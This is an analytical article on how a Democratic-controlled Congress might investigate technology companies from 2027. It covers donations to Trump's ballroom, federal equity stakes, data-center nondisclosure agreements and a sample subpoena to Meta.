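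The amounts emerged in October 2026. Political Wire's *Trust Hides Names of Trump Ballroom Donors* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that ten donors had supplied more than half of the $300 million raised for the ballroom and other Washington projects. The Trust for the National Mall, the nonprofit that manages the money, had left their names out of its public filing. On 15 October The Washington Post published details from an internal spreadsheet of all 67 donations above $10,000 recorded by late September, totaling $333 million. *Secret Documents Reveal Donors Behind $330 Million for Trump’s Ballroom* (Gruber, 2026) reproduced the article's opening paragraphs. Apple, Nvidia, Dish Network chairman Charles Ergen and the Adelson family, longtime Republican donors, had each committed $25 million, the largest amount on the list. Donors who had asked for anonymity accounted for at least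 $77 million.

Nvidia confirmed that it had donated to the ballroom but not how much, and described its support as "independent of any business interests," according to Reuters' *Nvidia, Apple each gave $25 million for Trump's ballroom, Washington Post reports* (2026). Apple declined to comment. The White House refused to release information about the donors. Its spokesman, Davis Ingle, accused critics of "alleging fake conflicts of interests" and said they would also complain if taxpayers were paying. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Records reveal $600M estimate for Trump's ballroom project, with half from taxpayers* (2026) described documents that put the cost at about $600 million, more than half of it public money.

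The Post also calculated that half of the donations came from companies that had held federal contracts in Trump's second term, or from their executives. That overlap is weaker evidence of corruption than it sounds, because most large American companies sell something to the government or need its approval for something. The anonymous gifts give a committee a better reason to investigate, because Congress cannot check for conflicts of interest without knowing who gave. A subpoena for the names would have an obvious legislative purpose, since Congress could pass a law requiring presidents to disclose such donors.

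### Government stakes in companies

The administration has also bought shares in companies or taken warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. In late July, Roytburg's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) put the total at about $26.7 billion across 30 deals. By 23 October the portfolio had reached 40 companies, according to DeHaven's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (2026). A week later, Basu put the total at roughly $30 billion across more than 40 companies.

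The government publishes no single list of its holdings. The Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the Development Finance Corporation, an agency Congress set up to invest abroad, made the deals separately. Only the corporation has clear legal authority to own shares. The most complete public account is *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. A Treasury spokesperson told Roytburg that agencies report their stakes "in different ways" depending on the law behind each stake. Some announced deals, including nine with quantum-computing companies, resembled preliminary terms more than signed agreements. Several recipients, such as the startup xLight, are private companies that file nothing with securities regulators, so a committee might have to ask them directly what they agreed to.

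The largest and best-documented stake is in Intel, which agreed in August 2025 to issue 433.3 million shares to the Commerce Department at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion. The stake, 9.9% of the chipmaker, was worth $42 billion in July 2026. The department has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The deal also removed terms from an earlier $2.2 billion grant that had let the government reclaim money or share in profits. Trump also has a personal interest, because accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets in a trust.

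Democrats are asking how the administration chose the companies and whether political connections helped. Some Intel shareholders, by contrast, call the government's deal with the company an "extortionary" seizure and are suing Intel's board, the Commerce Department and Lutnick to undo it. They argue that the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, does not let the government demand shares in return for a grant. Lutnick says federal law authorized the deal and that it matters to the defense industry, according to *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (Rami and Griffin, 2026). Intel's directors have asked the court to dismiss the case.

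If the shareholders are right, the administration pressured Intel rather than favoring it, and the company's internal emails could embarrass the administration more than they embarrass Intel's executives. Other companies may have lobbied for the government's money. A committee that treated all 40 companies as beneficiaries of favoritism would probably misread some of the deals.

Trump has suggested extending the policy to AI. In June 2026 he said the public would become "very rich" if the government held stakes in leading AI companies (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*). He said he planned to discuss the idea with executives, but later reports indicated that the executives had not yet received invitations.

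### Palantir's contracts

Federal contracts are easier to trace than gifts or stakes, because agencies publish most awards. In the summer of 2025 the Army announced an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of software and services from Palantir over ten years. The agreement combined 75 existing contracts and does not require the Army to spend the full amount.

Palantir is also a ballroom donor. Some Democrats suspect that companies close to Trump get contracts more easily. But Palantir won large contracts under earlier presidents, including Biden, so the size of the Army agreement does not show favoritism. Better evidence would be that officials skipped a competition, wrote requirements to suit one company or overruled their own contracting staff. Much of that evidence would be in agency files, and Palantir's emails would show what it asked for and whom it asked.

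### Letters from the minority

Democrats began writing to technology companies before Trump took office. In January 2025 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet asked several companies connected with the inauguration gifts why they had donated and whether they had discussed the gifts with Trump's team. Altman posted the letter on X and wrote that his gift was personal, not a company decision, and that he had never received such a letter for donating to Democrats.

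That June, lawmakers led by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wrote to Palantir to ask about its government contracts and its work with taxpayers' records. The New York Times had reported that the company's software could help agencies combine personal data on Americans. Palantir publicly disputed the report and denied enabling mass surveillance.

The letters about the ballroom asked more directly about a possible exchange. On 22 December 2025 Richard Blumenthal (2025), the ranking member of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, wrote to people and companies that had reportedly attended the October fundraising dinner but were missing from the White House's list of donors. They included the casino company Las Vegas Sands and Parsons, an engineering company that does defense work. His office had heard that at least one unlisted guest had in fact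 contributed. He asked each company:

- whether it had given or pledged money, and whether Trump, his officials or anyone connected with his family had suggested the amount;
- who had invited it to the dinner, who had asked it to donate, and what they had discussed;
- whether it had signed any agreement about the donation;
- whether the White House had let it choose to stay off the public list, and why it had done so;
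- what lobbying contacts it had had with the White House or any agency since 20 January 2025, with dates and subjects.

Blumenthal set a deadline of 7 January 2026, and neither company appears to have replied publicly. Ten months after the letters, the Post reported that the fundraisers' records showed a $25 million commitment from the Adelson family, which controls Las Vegas Sands.

A Democratic chair could turn these questions into a subpoena with little rewriting. The first and last questions are the most useful together, because an investigator could compare the date of a gift with the dates of a company's lobbying meetings. Blumenthal also told the recipients to preserve their records. A company that destroyed its files after receiving his letter would struggle to argue that it had not expected an investigation.

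Democrats also wrote to agencies. Warren, who is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, questioned Lutnick about the Intel investment. Jamie Raskin, who is set to chair House Judiciary, said he had sent more than 200 investigative letters in two years and that most had gone unanswered, according to Raw Story's *'Blatant criminality'* (2026). He did not say how many went to agencies and how many to companies, so the figure cannot show how often technology companies ignored him. From January, a committee could subpoena the material Democrats requested in these letters.

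### Planning before the election

By the summer of 2026, Democrats were deciding what to investigate if they won. In early July, *Democrats lay out investigation priorities if they retake the House* (Green, 2026) described a focus on scandals involving Trump and his family. In August the plans extended to companies and other allies. A senior Democratic aide told Reuters about a new strategy to hold Trump accountable, and according to Raw Story's *Dems hatch unorthodox plan to finally ‘hold Trump accountable’* (2026), senior members and committee aides were considering hearings, subpoenas and document requests. Schroppe (2026) reported in *House Democrats favor investigations over immediate impeachment if elected* that House Democrats preferred investigating Trump-linked companies to impeaching Trump immediately.

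The Wall Street Journal's *Democrats Are Gearing Up for a Wave of Investigations Into Trump* (2026) reported in August that administration officials were preparing for possible subpoenas while Democrats set out their targets. Henrietta Treyz of the research firm Veda Partners told Rami and Griffin that she expected Democratic committees to summon executives, at some risk to their companies' brands and share prices.

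Republicans also used the prospect of Democratic investigations to rally their voters. House Speaker Mike Johnson told Christian conservatives in 2026 that Democrats would "go after the president's family, the Cabinet, his donors and friends." He was largely right about the targets, though Democrats would dispute his account of their motives. Robert Garcia, then the ranking member of the House Oversight Committee, spent part of the fall recess planning investigations with senior staff in California. He said the committee would begin with four subjects: corruption in Trump's family, the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration agency, corporate corruption, and the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Raw Story's *Democrats 'champing at the bit'* (2026) drew both men's remarks from a Rolling Stone report.

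When Basu surveyed the plans on 30 October, the possible corporate targets included oil companies, whose executives Trump had asked to raise $1 billion for his 2024 campaign, and nine law firms that had promised $940 million in free legal services after he put pressure on the profession. The possible technology targets included ballroom donors, recipients of government investment, Musk's businesses and AI developers. Basu expected Democrats to question AI leaders, including Zuckerberg, about pressing Trump to back off safety regulation, but quoted no Democrat who had promised to subpoena Zuckerberg.

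## The Democratic plan to seek evidence from companies, November 2026

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, they will chair the committees and can back their letters with subpoenas. The Senate majority matters because the Senate can enforce its subpoenas against companies more easily than the House can.

Trump keeps control of the executive branch, including the prosecutors who would have to act on a criminal contempt referral. The day after the election, a White House official told Newsweek that Democrats should remember who still controls the federal government (Gooding, *Democrats plan avalanche of subpoenas for Trump admin*, 2026).

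### What Democrats promised in election week

Robert Garcia, the incoming chair of House Oversight, posted "LAWYER UP" on election night. Gooding counted this among the warnings to administration officials. Verma (2026) treated it as a warning to business in *Inside the investigative blitz coming for Trump's corporate allies*, a Washington Post article of 6 November. Garcia may well have meant both, since he had already listed corporate corruption among his committee's first subjects.

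Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts was more specific, joking on X the same night that Democrats would print so many subpoenas that tech executives would have to "plant new forests." Of the election-week statements by named Democrats, this comes closest to a direct promise to subpoena technology executives. But Markey cannot issue subpoenas on his own, so he was describing what he hoped his party would do.

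Other speeches were vaguer. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mocked the "titans of Silicon Valley" for digging bunkers while they warned that their own AI could wipe out humanity. Abdul El-Sayed, who had just won a Senate seat in Michigan, promised to take on corporations and billionaires. By 4 November, two House members had talked about summoning witnesses, but not from technology companies. Delia Ramirez of Illinois told a list of current and former immigration officials to clear their schedules, and Analilia Mejia of New Jersey said Democrats would "toss out subpoenas like Mardi Gras beads." Lauren Bis, a White House spokesperson, responded that Democrats who chose "sham investigations" would be working against the American people.

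Jamie Raskin, who is set to chair House Judiciary, was more careful. He told The Washington Sun that his staff was reviewing its opportunities but that "we're not targeting particular corporations," according to Raw Story's *Mass CEO resignations eyed as plan hatched to haul corporate titans* (2026), published on 5 November. A chair has good reason to be careful, because a company's lawyers can quote hostile remarks against a subpoena, even though such remarks rarely defeat one in court.

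### The reasoning behind the plan

The Post's article and a report by the news channel MS NOW on 9 November described how Democrats hoped to get evidence from an uncooperative administration. Four people familiar with the planning spoke to MS NOW, and Raw Story's *Clever end-run around Trump’s looming subpoena defiance outlined by Dems* (2026) summarizes what they said:

1. Trump and his appointees will widely refuse subpoenas for documents and testimony.
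2. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute them, and if a contempt finding led to fines, the government could simply pay.
3. Much of the relevant evidence also sits in the email accounts and files of companies, law firms and former officials.
4. These companies and people are far more likely to comply.

Jamie Bair, who leads the congressional investigations practice at the law firm Crowell & Moring, gave the Post a similar account on the record. Bair expects committees to write to the administration, get no answers, and then send companies more detailed letters about their dealings with officials. Robert Kelner of Covington & Burling told the Post there was "no question" that a wave of investigations would come. His colleague Daniel Suleiman, a former Justice Department official, told MS NOW what he expected committees to demand. All three know how committees work, but their firms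 also profit when worried companies seek advice.

Raskin confirmed part of the plan later in November. According to Raw Story, he said that if the administration stonewalled, Democrats could go to court, use Congress's own powers, or look for evidence from whistleblowers and people in the private sector. He presented companies as one option among several, while the anonymous sources had made them sound like the main one.

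The more detailed claims about targets have no named source. Two people familiar with the plans told the Post that Apple, Meta and Elon Musk's companies would be early targets, for reasons ranging from immigration-tracking apps to data centers. That is hard to reconcile with Raskin's denial unless the two people meant other committees or Raskin meant only that his staff had not yet chosen. The Post interviewed five anonymous people in all, including staffers, lobbyists and lawyers, and reviewed recordings of meetings. Some of the five may also have spoken to MS NOW, so the two reports do not necessarily confirm each other.

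### Whether officials would refuse, and who would prosecute

Officials may comply with some subpoenas. White House counsel Will Scharf told Bloomberg in mid-November that whether the White House would honor a subpoena "depends on the subpoena." Raskin's earlier letters went unanswered, but he sent them from the minority and recipients could legally ignore them, so they are weak evidence of how an agency would treat a subpoena. Officials may also cooperate because they need money from Congress. Democrats confronted Pam Bondi over the Justice Department's budget proposals earlier in 2026, when she was still attorney general. Starting in January, the department will need Democratic votes to pass its budget.

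Democrats have better reason to expect no prosecutions. The Justice Department has long claimed the right to ignore contempt referrals, and Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, said on 8 November that he might prosecute members of Congress over their plans for companies. But a department that would not charge a cabinet secretary for defying Congress also has little reason to charge a chief executive who did so to protect the president.

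Seeking evidence from companies therefore does not make criminal contempt more useful, but it makes civil enforcement easier, because the Senate's enforcement statute covers companies but not officials who claim a governmental privilege. A company would also have to pay its own fines.

### What company files would contain

When a company and an official exchange emails, both usually keep copies, so a committee can get the emails from the company without the agency's help. Suleiman expects subpoenas to cover these exchanges and companies' internal communications. The internal messages, which no agency would have, could be more revealing because they might show what a company wanted from Trump and what it thought a donation would achieve.

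Democrats told MS NOW that one of their most promising subjects was the "pay-to-play" market around the administration. Clients have reportedly paid Trump-connected lawyers millions of dollars to seek pardons, contracts and relief from antitrust cases. Such payments leave invoices and engagement letters, and a committee could ask clients what they expected in return. Some clients would claim attorney-client privilege, but that claim would be weak for fee amounts or ordinary lobbying because the privilege mainly protects legal advice.

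However, a company's files cannot show why the government made a decision. Suppose a software company paid a lobbyist $2 million, and three months later the Justice Department dropped an antitrust case against it. The company might have the invoice, the lobbyist's pitch and an email from its chief executive celebrating the news. It would not have a memo showing whether the department's own lawyers had advised dropping the case because the evidence was poor or had urged their superiors to continue. Any such memo would be in the department's files, and Democrats expect the department to refuse to hand it over.

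A committee relying only on company records could more easily show that someone tried to buy influence than that the attempt worked. Former officials and whistleblowers might supply some of the missing evidence. Promises made over dinner or by phone would leave no record unless someone took notes or later described them to a colleague.

### Why a company might still refuse

Companies usually give committees at least some information, and Bair told the Post they were more likely to respond than the administration. They have customers, lenders and shareholders who dislike public fights with Congress. A senior congressional aide told MS NOW about holding 15 meetings with corporate lawyers in 72 hours, after lawyers such as Suleiman advised likely targets to approach committee staff first. Those meetings show that companies want to know what to expect, but the companies may still withhold their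 most damaging emails.

Some businesses were already distancing themselves from Trump's family. In a New York Times essay of 23 November, the journalist Noah Shachtman noted that the betting platform Kalshi had ended its tie to Donald Trump Jr. and that shares in Dominari Holdings had fallen by more than half. Chapman (2026), in *MAGA companies frantic as investigators zero in on one target above all*, summarized the essay and quoted Donald Sherman of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, who said that scrutiny "significantly raises the cost of doing business." Congressional scrutiny may have contributed to these changes, but Dominari's shares could have fallen for other reasons.

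Companies also have reason to fear Trump. Lobbyists were trying to win over the incoming majority without provoking a president known for punishing his critics, according to Raw Story's *Trump's corporate allies are digging an escape tunnel* (2026). The administration can withhold a contract or merger approval much faster than the House can get a final order in court. On 20 November, Trump ordered federal contractors to "coordinate" with the White House before cooperating with congressional investigators. Yet many companies doubted that he would protect them from Democrats, according to an MS NOW report from two days after the election, cited in Raw Story's *‘People are terrified’* (2026).

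Meta earns most of its money from advertisers and Apple from consumers, so losing federal contracts would hurt them less than it would hurt Palantir or Musk's SpaceX. Apple and Meta still have to worry about tariffs and antitrust cases. The plan will probably work best on companies that depend least on federal contracts, though contractors' files might hold the evidence Democrats want most.

The timing also gives companies a reason to delay. The new Congress ends on 3 January 2029, and Trump's term ends 17 days later, so for as long as a House committee can press its first subpoenas, the administration will be able to retaliate against companies that comply. A company can delay without openly defying the committee by sending harmless documents promptly and negotiating for months over the others, as Meta did with Jim Jordan in 2023.

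### The committees most likely to act

Reporters already describe Garcia and Raskin as incoming chairs, and Elizabeth Warren is in line to lead Senate Banking. For the other panels, the table lists the current top Democrat, who usually becomes chair when the majority changes but is not certain to.

| Committee | Likely chair | Relevant jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| House Oversight and Government Reform | Robert Garcia | Government operations, including federal purchasing |
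| House Judiciary | Jamie Raskin | Antitrust, civil liberties and the Justice Department |
| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone | Communications, consumer protection and energy |
| House Armed Services | Adam Smith | The Defense Department and its contracts |
| Senate Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Elizabeth Warren | Export controls, securities and banking |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Maria Cantwell | Communications, consumer protection and technology policy |
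| Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations | Richard Blumenthal | Misconduct and mismanagement in government and business |

Garcia will probably be the most important of these for technology companies. His committee can investigate a company's dealings with almost any agency, and if the House keeps its current rules, he can issue subpoenas without a vote.

In a private online meeting on 5 November, a lawyer at a prominent Washington firm told executives to watch the two foreign affairs committees as well, because people close to the administration have done so much business with foreign governments. The lawyer also expected Republicans to run an aggressive counter-campaign, particularly if Jordan became House minority leader. Even without subpoena power, Republicans can question witnesses and publish their own version of the evidence.

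Several committees could claim jurisdiction over the same company. Musk's businesses involve military launches, satellite internet, social media and AI, which fall under at least four of the committees in the table. If those committees do not coordinate, companies can complain of duplicate demands and offer each committee whatever the last one accepted.

### Letters telling people to keep their records

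By 23 November Garcia and Raskin had begun sending preservation letters, which tell recipients to keep documents because an investigation is coming. Raskin wrote to federal law enforcement agencies. Raw Story reported that Garcia wrote to a dozen people around Trump, including Donald Trump Jr., Eric Trump and the White House aide Stephen Miller.

The recipients named in that report are agencies, officials and members of the Trump family, not technology companies. Some companies had received earlier notices, such as those Blumenthal sent about the ballroom in December 2025. A preservation letter does not force anyone to hand over documents, but Raskin's letters could support the plan to seek evidence from companies. If a company produces an email that an agency claims not to have, investigators can ask what happened to the agency's copy.

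### The Groundwork Collaborative's list

Democrats also had outside advice from the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank whose staff includes former aides to Warren and Senator Bernie Sanders. In a dossier of about 180 pages that began circulating in October, the group urged Democrats to investigate hundreds of companies and executives. Le Mahieu published the dossier in *Soros-Linked Dark Money Group Hands Democrats Hit List*, an article in the conservative Daily Wire. According to the dossier, the group chose "high-value oversight targets" by looking for companies that had donated to the administration or had close ties with it, and that had reportedly received some benefit or special treatment.

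The list includes Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, along with companies such as JetBlue and McDonald's. The Daily Wire calculated that the listed companies make up about 40% of the S&P 500 and the Dow by weight. They are far fewer than 40% of the companies in those indexes, because a handful of technology giants account for much of the S&P 500's value. Groundwork's criteria are reasonable for deciding where to look, but they do not establish that a gift caused a benefit, and large companies that regularly deal with the government will meet them easily.

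Groundwork's director, Lindsay Owens, told the Sun that the group was talking about "resignations of major CEOs, hauling people in, material restitution," which goes beyond gathering information. If a committee adopted those aims, companies would have a stronger legal argument against its subpoenas than they have now. Congress can investigate in order to legislate, but punishing a company or ordering it to repay customers is work for the courts. Owens does not speak for any committee, though, and a chair could avoid the problem by tying a subpoena to a possible bill.

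The dossier's influence is uncertain. Multiple sources told the Sun that Warren, party leaders, and Democrats on the House Judiciary and House Oversight committees had been reviewing it. Politico reported that dozens of congressional offices had asked to meet the group. But Fox News' *Progressive group’s 182-page blueprint maps out potential Dem investigations into Trump* (2026) reports that a Democratic aide on House Judiciary told Semafor the dossier was "one of many" and added, "We all get a lot of emails."

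Fox also quoted an unnamed Senate staffer who said the new majorities would focus only on Trump's allies and donors. The staffer had not seen the dossier, and the prediction does not fit Garcia's stated plans, which include immigration enforcement and the Epstein files. Lobbyists also complained about the dossier, which one Democratic lobbyist described to Politico as "a McCarthy-style list of companies to haul before the camera."

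### Too many subjects

The senior aide told MS NOW that when House committee staff had to plan their first 100 days, "everybody turned in 15 years worth of work." Besides the pay-to-play market, the likely subjects included the Trump family's businesses, the Epstein files, the use of force by immigration agents, and the administration's deals with law firms, media companies and universities. Trump's reported role in reinstating Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive became another likely subject in late November. Garcia, Warren and the Democratic leaders of both chambers demanded answers about it, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

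Before the election, Democrats were split over how hard to pursue companies that had courted the White House, according to *Will business leaders face a backlash after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026). Some centrists feared that the party would look hostile to business, as they thought the Biden administration had. Jim Kessler of Third Way, a centrist think tank, told the Sun: "Big targets. Fewer targets. Go deep." In a report on 1 December, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, instead called for "aggressive, expansive use" of oversight and criticized the administration's "giveaways" to the AI industry, according to Raw Story's *Watchdog readies roadmap for Dems to deliver 'decisive blow' against Trump admin* (2026).

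Kessler's advice fits past investigations better. The House antitrust investigation of four companies took more than a year, and Jordan spent months on Meta alone. In two years, committees could send letters to hundreds of companies but pursue only a few that resisted. Companies have more reason to stall if they see that a committee has taken on too much.

A dozen staffers, advocates and company lawyers told Shachtman they expected Democrats to start with deals involving the children of Trump and his advisers, so technology companies may not come first. Investigating those deals could still lead to technology policy. One likely target was World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company backed by Trump's children. Emirati investors reportedly bought 49% of it before the United States eased exports of chips to Abu Dhabi. A committee investigating that sale would want to know who had lobbied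 for the chip decision, and chip companies might have some of that information.

### What voters wanted from the new Congress

PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reported that most midterm voters in the AP Voter Poll, which covered all 50 states, appeared exhausted and exasperated by Trump. Raw Story reported that roughly 70% wanted Congress to oversee the White House more closely and that a majority rated corruption as "crucial."

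Investigations do less well when voters have to rank them against other work. Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, reported an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, with a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points for the whole sample. These are the shares of registered voters who called each goal a high priority for the next Congress:

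| Goal | Approximate share of registered voters |
|---|---|
| Lower the cost of living | 8 in 10 |
| End the war with Iran | 7 in 10 |
| Investigate the Trump administration | 4 in 10 |
| Pass new laws regulating AI | 4 in 10 |
| Support Trump's agenda | 2 in 10 |

About 6 in 10 Democratic voters gave investigations high priority. About three-quarters of those who support democratic socialism did, compared with slightly under half of those who don't support it.

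The two polls are compatible, because someone can want Congress to watch Trump more closely and still care more about rent. Both results concern the administration, so they are a poor guide to how voters would react to a subpoena for Apple or Meta. Groundwork's Alex Jacquez told the Sun that scandals such as the jet Trump accepted from Qatar were "not interesting or motivating to anybody but hard-core Democrats," and that committees should concentrate on companies that voters blame for high prices. By that reasoning, committees would ask technology companies more about how data centers affect electricity bills than about who paid for the ballroom.

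## What lawmakers say they will ask about AI, data centers and Musk's companies

Democrats have gone furthest on data centers, where Jamie Raskin has already questioned five companies. Some of the other inquiries are based on old letters or anonymous sources. The tracker that Hendrix and Jackson keep for Tech Policy Press, a technology news site, sorts lawmakers' statements into ten subjects, including surveillance, Musk's businesses and Nvidia's chip exports. Chip exports became a separate dispute in November. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each of the other subjects related to AI, data centers and Musk.

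| Subject | What stands behind it | Committees with clear authority |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center secrecy | Raskin's questions to five companies | House Judiciary; House Energy and Commerce |
| Electricity costs | A Senate report co-written by Elizabeth Warren; senators' letters | House Energy and Commerce; Senate Energy and Natural Resources |
| AI safety rules | House Democrats' questions to OpenAI; press forecasts about lobbying | House Energy and Commerce; Senate Commerce |
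| Trump's use of Grok | A preservation letter from Raskin and Robert Garcia; anonymous sources for the link to Venezuela | House Oversight; House Armed Services |
| Palantir's immigration work | A 2025 letter; Garcia's plan to investigate the immigration agency | House Homeland Security; House Judiciary |
| Apple's hosting of apps | Two anonymous sources | House Judiciary |
| DOGE's access to data | A failed attempt to subpoena Musk in 2025; whistleblowers | House Oversight; Senate Homeland Security |
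| Starlink in Ukraine | Letters from 2023 and 2024 | House and Senate Armed Services |

### Electricity bills, federal land and permits

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states to restrict data center construction, and on 3 November voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. Opponents of data centers complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. These votes took place where data centers were already controversial, so they are a poor measure of national opinion. But Public Citizen's *The Secret Data Center Buildout* (2026) reported that seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centers in their own communities.

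Republicans are also under pressure over data centers. Semafor's *US tech leaders stage data center charm offensive* (2026) quoted one Republican senator as saying Americans were "on fire" against them, and reported that New York had banned their construction. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Brett Guthrie, advanced a bill to make large electricity users pay for the infrastructure that data centers need. The law firm Wiley, which described the bill in *No Matter Who Wins Telecom Media and Technology Companies Should Prepare Now*, expected data centers to stay at the top of the Democratic oversight agenda. Fewer Republicans would probably defend a company that resisted a subpoena about data centers than one that resisted questions about a donation to Trump.

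In October, Warren co-wrote a Senate report that accused major technology companies of misleading the public about the costs and benefits of data centers (Popli, 2026, *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers*). The senators found that a 100-megawatt site creates only about 100 jobs while its owner gets tax breaks on AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*. The companies refused to give the senators data on permanent jobs.

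Meta's own figures support the senators on jobs. In a June letter to the El Paso city council, Meta (2026) promised more than 300 operational jobs at a data center costing over $10 billion, and more than 4,000 skilled trade workers at peak construction. A letter to Mark Zuckerberg published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) put the project's size at up to one gigawatt. That would be about 30 permanent jobs per 100 megawatts, fewer than the Senate report's figure. Jobs are only part of what the city gets, since Meta also told the council that it had signed binding agreements on taxes, infrastructure and environmental protection.

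The committee's letter asked how Meta would power its Ohio and Texas sites with new gas plants. In April the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) published a separate letter to Zuckerberg about the energy and water used by data centers in Oregon, which has more than 100 of them.

Congress could go further and subpoena the demand forecasts a company gave its utility, its electricity contract and its own estimates of how a project would change household bills. The estimates would be the most revealing, because they might show that a company expected bills to rise even though it told residents they would not. Congress could then decide how to divide the cost of new transmission lines, which federal regulators oversee, but it would have more trouble setting household rates, which states regulate.

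Federal land and permits would connect data centers more directly to Trump. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, to host data centers and power plants. A committee could request each bidder's application, its emails with the department and the lease terms. If a donor won a site, investigators would want to know how its bid compared with the others, and the losing bidders would have an incentive to help. The House Natural Resources Committee oversees most federal land, but House Energy and Commerce has a stronger claim to Energy Department sites. Congress could respond with a law requiring open competition and published leases.

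### Secret agreements with local governments

Technology companies often ask officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) before discussing a data center. Amazon's cloud division had one with Pima County, Arizona, from March 2023. It barred the county from revealing even that the two were talking unless Amazon consented in writing, but allowed disclosures required by public-records law, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026).

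On 29 September 2026 Raskin wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle about these agreements. He asked what the agreements concealed about public subsidies and exemptions from tax, environmental and zoning laws, according to the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described the letters as partly an attempt to use voters' dislike of AI before the midterms, as quoted in Political Wire's *Jamie Raskin Probes Secret AI Data Center Deals* (2026). Raskin argued that residents "cannot weigh a project's costs against its benefits" when officials keep the basic facts secret.

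Amazon announced on 2 October that it had stopped using NDAs with government agencies for data centers. It did not say whether it had released officials from existing agreements. Google and Oracle also gave up the practice. *Jamie Raskin Is Scoring Big Wins For The American People* (Jones and Easley, 2026) credits Raskin's investigation. He may have hastened the change, since Amazon acted three days after he wrote. But Microsoft had ended its NDAs in March (Cooter, 2026, *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans*), and local opposition was growing anyway.

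Local reporters kept finding secrecy after the announcements. In November, an Atlanta television station found that Georgia governments had signed nondisclosure agreements with technology companies, and that a Google agreement with a county water authority contained pages of redactions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google promised more openness, according to WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026).

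Of the four companies Raskin wrote to about NDAs, Meta was the last to act. In October it was reviewing its use of them. On 7 December it said that it no longer asked officials to sign NDAs and had spent recent weeks ending existing ones with state and local governments, according to 金融界's *Meta不再要求政府官员签署数据中心项目保密协议，以回应透明度担忧* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial news site. Common Dreams' *After Pushing Other Tech Giants to Drop Data Center NDAs* (2026) reported that Raskin was also asking Musk's AI business, SpaceXAI, that day about NDAs that had kept residents of Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi, from learning about the energy use and pollution of SpaceXAI's data centers.

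### A worked example: a subpoena to Meta

Two anonymous people told Verma in November that Meta's NDAs were an early target. The best-documented case is in Louisiana, where Meta is building a $50 billion data center campus in Richland Parish. Governor Jeff Landry signed an NDA on 23 April 2024 with Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary, according to WRKF's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026).

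The larger NDA counts in the Louisiana reporting are weaker evidence about Meta. Reporters found at least 54 NDAs signed by elected officials since early 2024, but Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that these covered various kinds of projects. Hawkins (2026), in *'A muzzle on elected officials'*, described officials who signed while Amazon planned $12 billion of data centers. More than 100 state employees also signed NDAs, but with the governor's office, according to The Lens' *Gag order more than 100 Louisiana state employees signed NDAs* (2026). If a committee cited all of these as Meta's demands, the company's lawyers could easily correct it.

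Representative Julia Letlow, a Louisiana Republican, signed an NDA with Laidley in June 2024 and began buying Meta and Nvidia stock within months, KPEL 96.5 reported. She did not disclose the trades for more than a year. The STOCK Act, which bars members from trading on confidential information they get through their work, requires disclosure within 45 days. The late disclosure complicates one of the industry's arguments for NDAs, that they help people avoid "running afoul of insider trading rules," as Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* put it. It does not establish that she traded on anything Meta told her.

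Suppose House Oversight subpoenaed Meta in February 2027. A narrow version might cover January 2024 to December 2026 and request:

- every NDA about a data center that Meta or a subsidiary signed with a federal, state or local official, including members of Congress, and any notice ending it;
- documents sufficient to show when Meta's staff had to ask for an NDA and what they could not tell the public;
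- any request that a government withhold or redact records about a data center, or clear a public statement with Meta first;
- the forecasts of electricity use, water use and household bills that Meta gave officials or utilities before announcing each site;
- Meta's communications with the White House and federal agencies about land, permits or power for those sites.

The phrase "documents sufficient to show" lets Meta send a policy manual instead of every email that mentions the policy. The subpoena leaves out chip designs, legal advice and Meta's political donations. It also leaves out the company's hiring of Millard Mule, Landry's former policy director, who left in January 2026 and whose lobbying clients now include Meta. State ethics rules cover that hiring more clearly than any federal law does.

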